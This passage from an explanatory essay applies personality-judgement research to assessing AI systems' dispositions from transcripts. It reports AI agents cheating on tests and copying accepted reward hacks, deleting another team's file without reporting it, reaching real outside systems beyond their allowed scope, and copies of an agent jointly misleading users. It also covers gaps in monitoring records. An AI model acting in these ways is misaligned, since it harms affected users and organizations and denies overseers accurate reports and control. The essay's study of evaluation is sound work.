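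Cronbach also worked out how much a judge's estimates should vary between targets. To minimize squared error, the spread of her estimates should equal the actual spread multiplied by the correlation between her estimates and the truth. For example, a teacher estimates her pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16, and her estimates correlate .40 with the real scores. If she spreads her estimates by the full 16 points, her average squared error is 307. If she gives every pupil the average, it is 256. The best spread is 0.40 × 16 = 6.4 points, which reduces the error to 215.

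When a judge's ratings correlate below .50 with the true values, using the full spread of ratings produces more error than rating everybody as average. Cronbach cites another researcher's evidence that judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing a typical member of his group than by trying to describe him as an individual. A model rater that uses a full ten-point scale after reading one short transcript is likely to have the same problem.

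### Normative and distinctive accuracy

Many psychologists now separate the two kinds of knowledge with Jeremy Biesanz's Social Accuracy Model. Normative accuracy means being right because the target resembles the typical one, and distinctive accuracy means being right about how this target differs from it. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, used the model in a study of 547 students, who met one another in pairs for two or three minutes and then rated each other on 24 descriptions. The model predicts each rating with an equation:

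Y_pti = β₀ + β₁·N_i + β₂·(T_ti − N_i) + e_pti

*Y_pti* is observer *p*'s rating of target *t* on item *i*, such as "is outgoing". *N_i* is the average student's score on that item, *T_ti* is the target's own score, and *e_pti* is error. The slope *β₁* measures normative accuracy and *β₂* measures distinctive accuracy.

People usually achieve less distinctive accuracy than normative accuracy. According to Tissera and colleagues, seeing what is distinctive about someone takes more attention and effort, and observers are less likely to get it right by chance. If *β₂* is as low as .10, for example, and a student's own score for "is outgoing" is two points above the average student's on a scale from 1 to 7, his partner will rate him only 0.2 points higher than an average student. In the example of the three assistants, the observer who describes the typical assistant has a normative slope of 1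 and a distinctive slope of 0.

Normative accuracy is still useful because it helps an observer predict what most targets will do. But Tissera and colleagues point out that the average person's profile is flattering, since people report more good qualities than bad. An observer who merely thinks well of everyone will therefore score highly. To separate a positive opinion from knowledge of the norm, they asked 30 other people how desirable each item was and used the answers in their analysis. Studies of AI systems need a similar check because a rater who describes every assistant as polite and helpful will usually be right.

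*The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* tests a prediction from the psychologist David Kenny's model, that people who try to be accurate will notice more of what is distinctive about a person but rely less on what is typical. If the same applies to raters of transcripts, telling them to look closely could help them distinguish between assistants without reducing their overall error, and could even increase it.

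### How noise limits a correlation

Even a perfect understanding of the targets would not produce a correlation of 1 if the ratings or the criterion contained random error. The reliability of a measure is the correlation one would expect between two equally good versions of it, such as refusal rates from two different sets of ten requests. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the highest correlation to expect between them is:

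r_max = √(r_xx × r_yy)

*r_xx* and *r_yy* are the reliabilities of the ratings and the criterion. Suppose one rater's caution scores have a reliability of .30, and testers compare them with refusal rates that have a reliability of .81. The ceiling on the correlation is then √(.30 × .81) = .49. A rater whose scores correlate .40 with the refusal rates has reached about four fifths of that ceiling, even though .40 is far below a perfect correlation of 1.

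Researchers often divide the correlation they observed by the ceiling to estimate what it would be without noise. Here that gives .40 / .49 = .81. The result depends heavily on which kind of noise they remove. For extraversion, Connelly and Ones found an average correlation of .41 between self-ratings and one observer's ratings. It rose to .51 when they corrected both ratings for changes between occasions, such as in a rater's mood. It rose to .77 when they instead corrected the observers' ratings for disagreement between observers. The .77 estimates how well self-ratings would agree with the average of an unlimited number of observers, so a company that plans to use a single rater should not expect it.

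The ceiling also does not apply if the two measures share their errors. If testers calculate refusal rates from the same ten transcripts that the rater reads, an unusual run of refusals will raise both the rating and the criterion, and the correlation between them can exceed .49. A fair test uses separate conversations for the rating and the criterion.

### Panels of raters

Personality ratings by one person are rather unreliable. Connelly and Ones found that two observers of the same people correlated between .32 and .43 on average, depending on the trait. The usual remedy is to average several raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the effect of averaging over occasions, works for raters too. If one rater has a reliability of .30, a panel of five has:

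5 × .30 / (1 + 4 × .30) = .68

It takes ten such raters to pass .80, but only five if single raters start at .45, as friends and relatives do when they judge extraversion.

Averaging raters' scores reduces the errors that differ from rater to rater. If one rater is too impressed by warnings and another by short replies, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of this kind of error in the average of *k* raters is 1/*k* of the variance for a single rater. An error that all the raters make stays in the average at full size.

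The table illustrates this with invented figures. Each rater's scores have a variance of 100, of which 30 is common to all raters. In the third column, all 30 reflect how cautious the assistants really are. In the last column, only 15 do, and the other 15 come from a habit the raters share that is unrelated to caution, such as giving longer replies higher scores.

| Raters | Reliability of the panel | Correlation with real caution, no shared error | Correlation with real caution, half of the common part is error |
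|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .55 | .39 |
| 5 | .68 | .83 | .58 |
| 10 | .81 | .90 | .64 |
| 100 | .98 | .99 | .70 |

The second column is the same in both cases, so a researcher who has only the raters' scores cannot tell whether a panel with a reliability of .98 is almost perfect or has stopped improving at about .70.

Shared error is a serious concern with model raters because developers train them on similar text. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models score transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models agreed more with one another than with trained human raters. Combining the models' scores also made them match less closely with how much the teachers' pupils learned over the year, whether Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous verdicts or gave more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge.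 The human raters had watched videos of the lessons, so some of their disagreement with the models may come from what the transcripts left out. The study also rated teachers rather than AI systems. Even so, it shows that a larger panel of models can be less accurate.

Model raters can also disagree widely. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different developers identical instructions and the same transcripts of 1,946 company earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. The models scored each call on measures including the integrity of the company's culture and sentiment (how positive the language was). For each of these two measures, Boustanifar and Mansouri divided the variance in the scores into three parts.

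| Source of variance | Integrity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between calls on which the models agree | 12.8% | 74.0% |
| Some models giving higher scores to every call | 58.8% | 9.9% |
| Disagreement about particular calls, and random error | 28.4% | 16.1% |

Only about 13 per cent of the variance in integrity scores came from the text, and some of that may reflect mistakes that all seven models make. A low integrity score is therefore better evidence of which model produced it than of the company's integrity.

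How much a panel helps depends on what the user needs. For ranking calls, it does not matter if one model is harsher than another, as long as it is equally harsh to all. The reliability of a single model's ranking is therefore 12.8 / (12.8 + 28.4) = .31, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives .76 for the average of seven. For the level of a score, harshness does matter, because a different set of seven models could produce a different average. The reliability of the level is:

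12.8 / (12.8 + 58.8/7 + 28.4/7) = .51

A regulator could use such a panel to decide which companies to examine first, but should not require every company to score at least 0.7.

The models disagreed partly because they interpreted the terms differently. For a call in which the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model scored political risk at 0.75 because of the tariffs, while Alibaba's model noted the same discussion but scored the risk at zero. Boustanifar and Mansouri also could not identify the dependable scores by asking the models for their confidence. The average correlation between two models was 0.52 across all the measures and fell to 0.48 for calls on which both reported relatively high confidence.

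The seven models were inexpensive ones from 2025. When Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated part of the study with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026, the correlation between the two companies' models rose from .68 to .73 for how clearly managers answered and from .91 to .92 for sentiment. They did not repeat the test for integrity.

### Dividing a budget between raters, prompts and runs

A researcher who can collect only a limited number of ratings has to decide how to divide them among different models, different wordings of the instructions, and repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed, treats each of these as a separate source of error. The researcher first estimates how much variance each source contributes, then calculates how reliable different combinations of models, wordings and runs would be.

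Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method on simulated data, so the figures do not describe any real model. In the simulation, three models score 120 short texts by learners of English for how appropriately they ask a professor for more time. Each model uses four versions of the instructions and runs each version five times. The reliability of a ranking based on *p* prompts, *m* models and *r* runs is:

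G = S / (S + P/p + M/m + I/(p·m) + R/(p·m·r))

*S* is the variance between texts that holds across all prompts and models (1.089). *P* is how far different prompts change the ranking of the texts (0.052), and *M* is how far different models change it (0.154). *I* is the effect of particular combinations of prompt and model (0.072), and *R* is variation between runs (0.108). With one rating per text, G is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = .74. The table gives G for other ways to allocate the budget. The four-model row is a further calculation from the same formula.

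| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per text | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | .89 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 |

Repeating the same prompt with the same model is the worst use of the money, because it reduces only *R*. Adding models helps most, because disagreement between models is the largest source of error in the simulation. A researcher who checked only whether each model repeated its own scores would miss this disagreement. The typical agreement between runs was high, at .93, but a model that misreads a text in a particular way will usually misread it the same way on the next run.

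Kishore also built a shared bias into the simulation, so that all three models gave longer texts higher scores than the simulated human raters did. None of the reliability figures revealed it, and the models' combined scores still correlated .88 with the human average. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with text length. The gap grew by 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of length. Researchers who use model raters can run the same check for any feature they suspect of biasing the scores, provided they have human ratings or another criterion for some of the transcripts.

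Before using these formulas, a researcher has to decide what she wants to tell apart, called the "object of measurement" in the theory. This is the texts in Kishore's example, but the assistants when judging character. Each conversation is only a sample of what an assistant does, so the choice of conversations is another source of error. Suppose real differences in caution between assistants have a variance of 1, and changes in an assistant's relative caution from one conversation to another have a variance of 2. Raters' disagreements about particular assistants add 0.3, and everything else adds 0.7. The table shows four ways to allocate 40 ratings per assistant.

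| Conversations | Raters for each conversation | Reliability of the ranking of assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | .33 |
| 10 | 4 | .77 |
| 20 | 2 | .79 |
| 40 | 1 | .73 |

With these figures, two raters who read 20 conversations from each assistant do more than twice as well as 40 raters who all read the same single conversation from each. One rater who reads 40 conversations from each does slightly worse than the pair, because no second rater corrects that rater's errors about particular assistants.

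## Relevance: whether the situation brings out the trait

Suppose a company has transcripts of 1,000 sessions in which an assistant helped its programmers. Whenever the assistant reported that a test had passed, the test had passed. The company wants to know whether the assistant would stay honest if a lie made its work look better. The transcripts may contain almost no evidence about that, because when the code works, the truthful report is also the one the programmers want, and an assistant willing to lie would have written the same words.

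Relevance, the first stage of Funder's model, requires the target to do something that is relevant to the trait. An assistant's report is evidence about its honesty only if an honest assistant and a dishonest one would probably have written different reports. Whether they would have depends mostly on the situation, so an observer has to consider which traits the assistant had a chance to show in each conversation.

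### Strong and weak situations

Mischel called a situation strong if it leads almost everyone to act the same way, and weak if it leaves people room to differ. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so an observer learns little there about which drivers are cautious. An amber light is a weaker situation, in which cautious drivers stop and hasty ones drive on.

A weak situation can still be useless for judging a particular trait. A free afternoon in a park lets people do as they like, but it does not test their honesty unless someone finds a wallet on a bench. The psychologist Robert Tett and his colleagues developed trait activation theory, which *Personas Are Not People* (2026) summarizes as the view that situations activate traits through cues. To judge honesty, an observer therefore needs a situation that gives the target some reason to lie but leaves them free to tell the truth.

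Very different situations can bring out the same trait. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1937 that one tendency can appear in different words, emotions and actions. An honest assistant might admit a test failed, tell a user that his business plan would lose money, or refuse to write a reference in someone else's name.

Research on people supports the distinction between strong and weak situations. *Looking at the same interaction and seeing something different* (Wall, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) reports that observers tend to judge personality less accurately when the researcher fixes the topic or the rules, as in trivia quizzes, debates and toy-building tasks, than in unstructured conversation, where people can talk about anything. The usual explanation is that rules leave less room for people to behave differently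 from one another.

Wall and colleagues consider this division too broad, because a debate or an interview may restrict most behaviour and still bring out particular traits. A negotiation has rules, but it also rewards imagination and planning, and it can make people anxious. They therefore predicted that openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism would be easier to judge from a negotiation than from a getting-acquainted chat. By the same reasoning, an interviewer who asked a fixed list of questions about spreadsheets would learn little about a candidate's character, but could learn something about the candidate's honesty by asking about a manager who wanted to conceal a loss.

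### What narrows an assistant's behaviour

Most transcripts of AI systems come from fairly strong situations. The system prompt assigns a role, the task has an obvious correct result, and safety training has taught the model how to respond to familiar kinds of request.

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, measured how a role affects the personality a model shows. They told GPT-5.2 to be high in one of five personality traits, or gave it no such instruction, and had it act as a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer. Another model then rated its personality from the dialogues. As a salesperson, GPT-5.2 had similar personality profiles whichever trait the prompt specified, except for neuroticism. For openness, the role explained about 42 per cent of the variance in the ratings and the personality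 instruction about 25 per cent. For neuroticism, the instruction explained 93 per cent and the role only 3 per cent. A reader of sales transcripts would therefore find an anxious salesperson easy to recognize and an open-minded one difficult.

Explicit rules can hide a tendency to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0 per cent, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A reader who saw only the transcripts from the strictest prompt would form a much better opinion of the same models.

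Bad conduct under the strict prompt is strong evidence of a target's disposition, because a situation is a poor explanation for behavior it discourages. Eight models still cheated to pass tasks under that prompt, even though it gave them strong reasons not to.

Safety training can turn an obviously harmful request into a strong situation, at least for some models. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, asked seven models to write public statements on local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. One version of the request asked for honest advocacy. A subtle version asked for "the sharpest framing", brief caveats and less space for opponents' concerns. An overt version asked the model to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed. An AI model scored how far each reply enabled manipulation, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for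 four of the seven models.

| | Honest advocacy | Subtle request | Overt request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Claude Haiku refused or redirected every overt request, which gave it the best score in that column, but it scored worst on the subtle request. Its refusals reflect a real disposition to turn down overt requests for manipulation, but they do not show that it will resist a request that looks like ordinary editing.

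Shah and colleagues call the subtle request the most diagnostic condition because it made all seven models more manipulative. The overt request is more useful for telling the models apart, since their scores ranged from 1.0 to 4.0, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 for the subtle request. With only ten scenarios, small differences between the models may be due to chance.

### How test-makers create relevant situations

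Situations that bring out a trait may be rare in ordinary use, so researchers construct them. Most of these contain a temptation, a conflict between two aims, or a rule that does not clearly settle the case.

Each scenario in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) combines a moral norm, a pressure that makes breaking it advantageous, and two to four possible actions. Most scenarios also let the model wait, ask a question or refer the matter to someone else. In one, the model plays a release coordinator who has to enter a number of minutes in a record, and the prompt mentions a bonus, the coordinator's job and a log file. The small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct made the false entry in 20 of 32 runs, although it favoured the honest entry when the same case was described in the third person. In a twin scenario that replaced the sentences about the bonus, job and log file with mundane ones, the false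 entry was no longer the majority choice. The comparison shows that the pressure caused much of the dishonesty, which the first scenario alone could not have shown.

In tests of AI agents, the temptation is often a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks in a way that lets a program detect when an agent takes one. The tester must also avoid asking for the misconduct. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and notes that no model was specifically prompted to cheat.

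In the sepsis task in *Aligning AI Teams*, the aims conflict because no program could meet both the safety target and the cost limit. When rules are instead open to interpretation, observers may disagree about what good conduct would be. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) specified in advance which position a model should keep in each of nine scenes. In one, a student wants to leave nursing school in her last semester to run an online shop, and asks the assistant to "just be happy" for her. Most current models warned her twice and then apologized for the warning. Parikh counted this as giving in, but acknowledged that many readers would find it reasonable.

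Test-makers also have to find out whether a scenario separates the models at all. Parikh tried eight new scenes on 11 models and kept the six on which the models differed. *MTI* (2026), which describes a set of temperament tests for AI agents, shows how much scenarios can vary in this respect. Ten models asked to follow formatting rules all scored between 0.87 and 0.95, but when a user repeatedly disputed the models' opinions, the share they abandoned ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

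In Parikh's six new scenes, Anthropic's models gave in 7 per cent of the time and Meta's 58 per cent, but most of the difference came from one turn of one scene. The scenes were also chosen because models behave differently in them, so the gap in everyday conversations could be far smaller.

### Two attempts to measure dispositions with scenarios

Employers have long used situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic problem at work and ask the candidate to choose a response. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, built one for language models. Experts wrote 20 scenarios from police work, each with six reasonable responses, one for each of six personality traits, and a language model generated many variations. The tested models, chiefly the small Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, answered as invented police officers.

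For nearly every trait, the scenario scores predicted results on other tests better than self-reports did. For example, agreeableness in the scenarios correlated .70 with results on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with .51 for agreeableness in a standard personality questionnaire. This is evidence that choices in relevant situations reveal more about a model's traits than general self-descriptions do. However, some of the advantage may come from the format, since on EmoBench models also choose between responses to a described situation.

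The scenarios may not have measured the traits they were named after. Officers who scored higher on honesty-humility tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The scenario also explained 38.9 per cent of the variance in the responses, while the officer's persona explained only 3.8 per cent. Because the models only chose from a list, the study cannot show what they would do as agents with real tools.

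In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

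| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models' results range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, so these scenarios allow models to differ widely. Small gaps are much weaker evidence of a difference, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

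Models that score the same on one set of scenarios can also differ on another. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates on another set of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in two environments. Models may also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular set of situations, and a buyer should check how closely those situations resemble the intended work.

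### How much one transcript can tell

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation supports one description over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first description is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the odds she started with by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assistant is either firm (it usually stays honest under pressure) or pliable (it often does not), and the observer considers the two equally likely at first. The table gives invented probabilities of an honest report in three situations. In the routine session, the code works. In the temptation, a test has failed and an impatient user hopes to hear that it passed. In the overwhelming scenario, the prompt describes a disaster that will happen unless the assistant reports success.

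| | Firm assistant reports honestly | Pliable assistant reports honestly | Ratio after an honest report | Ratio after a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine session | 99.99% | 99.9% | 1.001 | 0.10 |
| Temptation | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Overwhelming scenario | 6% | 2% | 3.0 | 0.96 |

One honest report under temptation changes the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so the probability that the assistant is firm rises from 50 to 75 per cent. One honest report in a routine session leaves it at about 50 per cent. Even 1,000 routine sessions without a false report would raise it only to 71 per cent. A firm assistant would produce such a record about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) and a pliable one about 37 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 2.5. If the two kinds of assistant were equally honest in routine sessions, these sessions would not change the odds, however many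 there were.

The last column shows why an observer should not ignore routine transcripts altogether. If the assistant made a false report when nothing was at stake, the probability that it is firm would fall to about 9 per cent. But such reports are so rare that the observer would probably read thousands of sessions before finding one.

Three honest reports under three different temptations would give odds of 27:1, or a probability of 96 per cent. This assumes that each scenario provides independent evidence. Three runs of the same scenario would provide less evidence.

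### When the scenario forces the act

In the overwhelming scenario, a false report provides almost no evidence about a particular assistant, because nearly every assistant would make one. A tester who keeps adding pressure until the model misbehaves may get a dramatic transcript that shows how powerful the scenario is but very little about the model.

An experiment on groups of agents shows how strong a situation can become. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. When the record contained an example of cheating that the system had accepted, 94 per cent of those that saw it cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. Someone who read only the second set of transcripts would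 call almost every agent a cheat. The transcripts would show her that these models readily copy one another, which matters to anyone who runs a team of agents, but she could hardly use them to rank the models by honesty.

The exposure also had a lasting effect. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A tester who runs several scenarios in one conversation may therefore be measuring the effect of the earlier ones. Starting a fresh conversation for each scenario avoids this.

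Testers can limit the problem by varying the pressure. *MTI* counts the rounds of pressure it takes to change a model's stated opinion. The user begins with polite disagreement, then contradicts the model confidently, appeals to authority, applies emotional pressure and finally questions the model's competence. The count distinguishes a model that gives in at once from one that holds out until the fifth round. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares how often agents cheat on impossible coding tasks with and without added pressure. A test like this is fair only if the agent can report that the task is impossible and the tester counts that as the right answer.

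A scenario can also be too far from real use. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic argues that how much a worrying transcript matters depends partly on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in deployment. An unlikely scenario may still matter if millions of people use the assistant or the possible harm is severe, but a transcript from it is poor evidence of how the assistant usually behaves.

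### Reading compared with asking

An observer who only reads transcripts is limited to the situations that happened to occur. If the assistant declined to answer a question about a padlock, she may not be able to tell why from the transcript. An observer who can reply to the assistant can get the missing evidence by giving a reason for the request, asking what information would change the answer, or pressing the assistant after it refuses.

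An observer can probe an AI system more thoroughly than an interviewer can probe a person, because the model need not remember her earlier attempts. She can return to the same point in the conversation, change one sentence and have the model answer again, as often as she likes.

An observer who can ask questions becomes part of the situation. If she presses one assistant for ten messages and gives up on another after two, the first has had more opportunities to fail. Anthropic notes that in its own investigations, failure rates may differ between models partly because the investigators didn't find the version of a set-up most likely to make a particular model fail. Parikh avoided unequal questioning by writing all four of the user's messages in advance and sending them to every model, whatever it replied. That makes the models comparable, but the user can't react to an evasive answer or follow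 up an unexpected one.

An observer who wants to know how one assistant might fail should ask it follow-up questions, while one who wants to compare assistants should send them all the same messages. An observer can also combine the two methods by exploring freely with a few assistants, turning the most revealing exchanges into fixed scenarios, and running those on other assistants.

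## Availability: what the transcripts contain and leave out

Availability, the second stage of Funder's model, requires relevant behaviour to reach the observer. Among people, privacy and distance limit availability, because a colleague sees someone at work but not at home. With AI systems, it depends mostly on what a company records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. If a company deletes its logs after three days, an observer who arrives a week later cannot read a session in which an assistant lied to a programmer about a failed test. She will also miss the lie if the company gives her only sessions that users rated highly and the programmer rated that one poorly.

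### Gaps in the record

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and several developers show users only a summary of that reasoning. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that the test failed but the user is impatient, and then reports a pass. A reader who has the full reasoning can tell this lie from an honest mistake. A reader who has only the summary "Checked the tests and prepared the report" cannot. (Whether she should trust written reasoning is a separate question.)

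An agent's transcript records the commands it sent and the replies it received, but not everything the commands did. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The transcript of such a run might show a web address and a successful upload, but a reader would have to look elsewhere to learn whether a stranger then read the uploaded message or ran the uploaded code.

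The transcript can also contain false information about the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A reader who believed the prompt would have mistaken a real break-in for an exercise.

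Behaviour may also be spread over several transcripts. If an agent divides a job among copies of itself, one copy may delete a failing test and another may truthfully report that all remaining tests pass. Each transcript looks fairly harmless on its own, and a reader must have both to see that the copies together misled the user. The same problem arises when an assistant saves notes in one session and uses them in the next.

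Even a company that keeps its transcripts can have trouble finding the relevant ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four break-ins. The company had delegated the search to an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered this set in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator, and it contained the fourth break-in, from January.

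Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, but an incident that left none of those signs would not have reached Claude's review.

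An observer should record a gap as unknown, not as good or bad behaviour. METR (2026), a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR also criticized the survey's small sample, in which a single answer matters more. Missing transcripts may also be the most important ones. If a faulty command crashes the machine that keeps the log, the sessions with the most serious errors are the most likely to be missing.

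### Who chose the transcripts

Suppose an assistant lies in 50 of its 1,000 sessions. If the developer publishes 20 sessions chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains a lie is nearly two in three. If an employee instead picks 20 honest sessions for the company's website, readers would see the same honesty from an assistant that never lied, so they learn nothing about how honest this one is.

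A critic who posts an assistant's five worst conversations out of a million proves that it sometimes behaves badly. That may be important, but almost any assistant would look bad in its five worst conversations. To estimate how often the assistant behaves like this, a reader needs to know how many conversations the critic searched and how he chose which to post.

A company's report on its own models also presents selected evidence, even if nobody intends to mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they have dispositions their developers did not want. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of the models. METR read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in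 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that these examples led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A member of the public who read the report just as carefully would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Better reasoning could not have corrected her error, because it would have come from the evidence available to her. Even with the examples, METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

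METR's review also depended on a selection. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on the internal report, so they knew only what Anthropic's staff had decided to write down. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

In November METR had much better access but could publish less of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second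 reader would therefore be especially useful, but the public has to rely on METR's interpretation.

A statement about redactions can at least show readers how much they are missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Anyone who publishes a set of transcripts could similarly give the total number of transcripts, the rule for choosing which to publish, and the kinds of material removed.

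### How much behaviour an observer needs

Once an observer has a fair selection of transcripts, she has to decide how much of it to read. Research on people suggests that even short samples can be informative. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from studies in which observers saw or heard less than five minutes of someone's behaviour. The observers' judgements correlated .39 on average with separately measured outcomes. Observers who had less than half a minute did not do significantly worse than those who had four or five minutes.

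In *Half a Minute*, a well-known study of this kind, Ambady and Rosenthal showed strangers silent clips of 13 college teachers, about 30 seconds per teacher. The strangers' overall impressions correlated .76 with ratings from the teachers' own students. With only 13 teachers, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .36 to .92. The students may also have been responding to the same lively manner as the strangers, in which case the correlation shows agreement about manner more than insight into teaching.

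Other studies have found that longer observation helps, as it did modestly in Blackman and Funder's experiment. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* compared one-minute excerpts with the full five-minute videos. Nonverbal behaviour measured in a single minute predicted other variables somewhat less well than behaviour measured over the whole video, but for five of the six behaviours, two minutes combined predicted them nearly as well as the whole video.

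These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ambady and Rosenthal compared different studies, and those with longer observations may also have differed in their targets, observers and outcomes, which can hide a modest benefit from extra time. An experiment that changes only the length of observation is a better test of whether extra time helps.

In a 2006 experiment, Letzring, Wells and Funder varied both the amount of information and its relevance to personality. They put students who had never met into groups of three and assigned each group to one of five situations. The students then judged one another, and the researchers compared these judgements with a combination of the students' self-ratings, ratings by their acquaintances and ratings by clinicians who had interviewed them. The students were more accurate when they had more information and when it was more relevant.

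More material also brings diminishing returns. The second minute of a conversation usually resembles the first, whereas a new situation may bring out something different. Researchers who add situations often add observers too, so part of the gain in accuracy comes from averaging the observers' errors, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. To test whether more transcripts help, a company should therefore vary the number of transcripts but not the number of observers.

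The research on brief observation supports quick judgements only about behaviour the target shows nearly all the time. If an assistant flatters users in most of its replies, an observer will usually notice within five replies. But if it deletes a user's files in one session out of 5,000, its first five sessions will almost certainly look the same as those of an assistant that never does.

### Judging from text alone

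Transcripts contain words but not the faces, voices and gestures that supplied most or all of the evidence in many of these studies. The strangers in *Half a Minute* judged teachers without hearing them speak, so the correlation of .76 is almost no evidence of how well people judge dispositions from text.

Ambady and Rosenthal's larger analysis is more relevant. They found no relationship between accuracy and the type of behaviour observers judged, such as facial expression, speech or tone of voice, which suggests that no single channel is indispensable. Scherer and colleagues found in 1977 that observers tended to judge conscientiousness and emotional stability more accurately from words and images together than from images alone.

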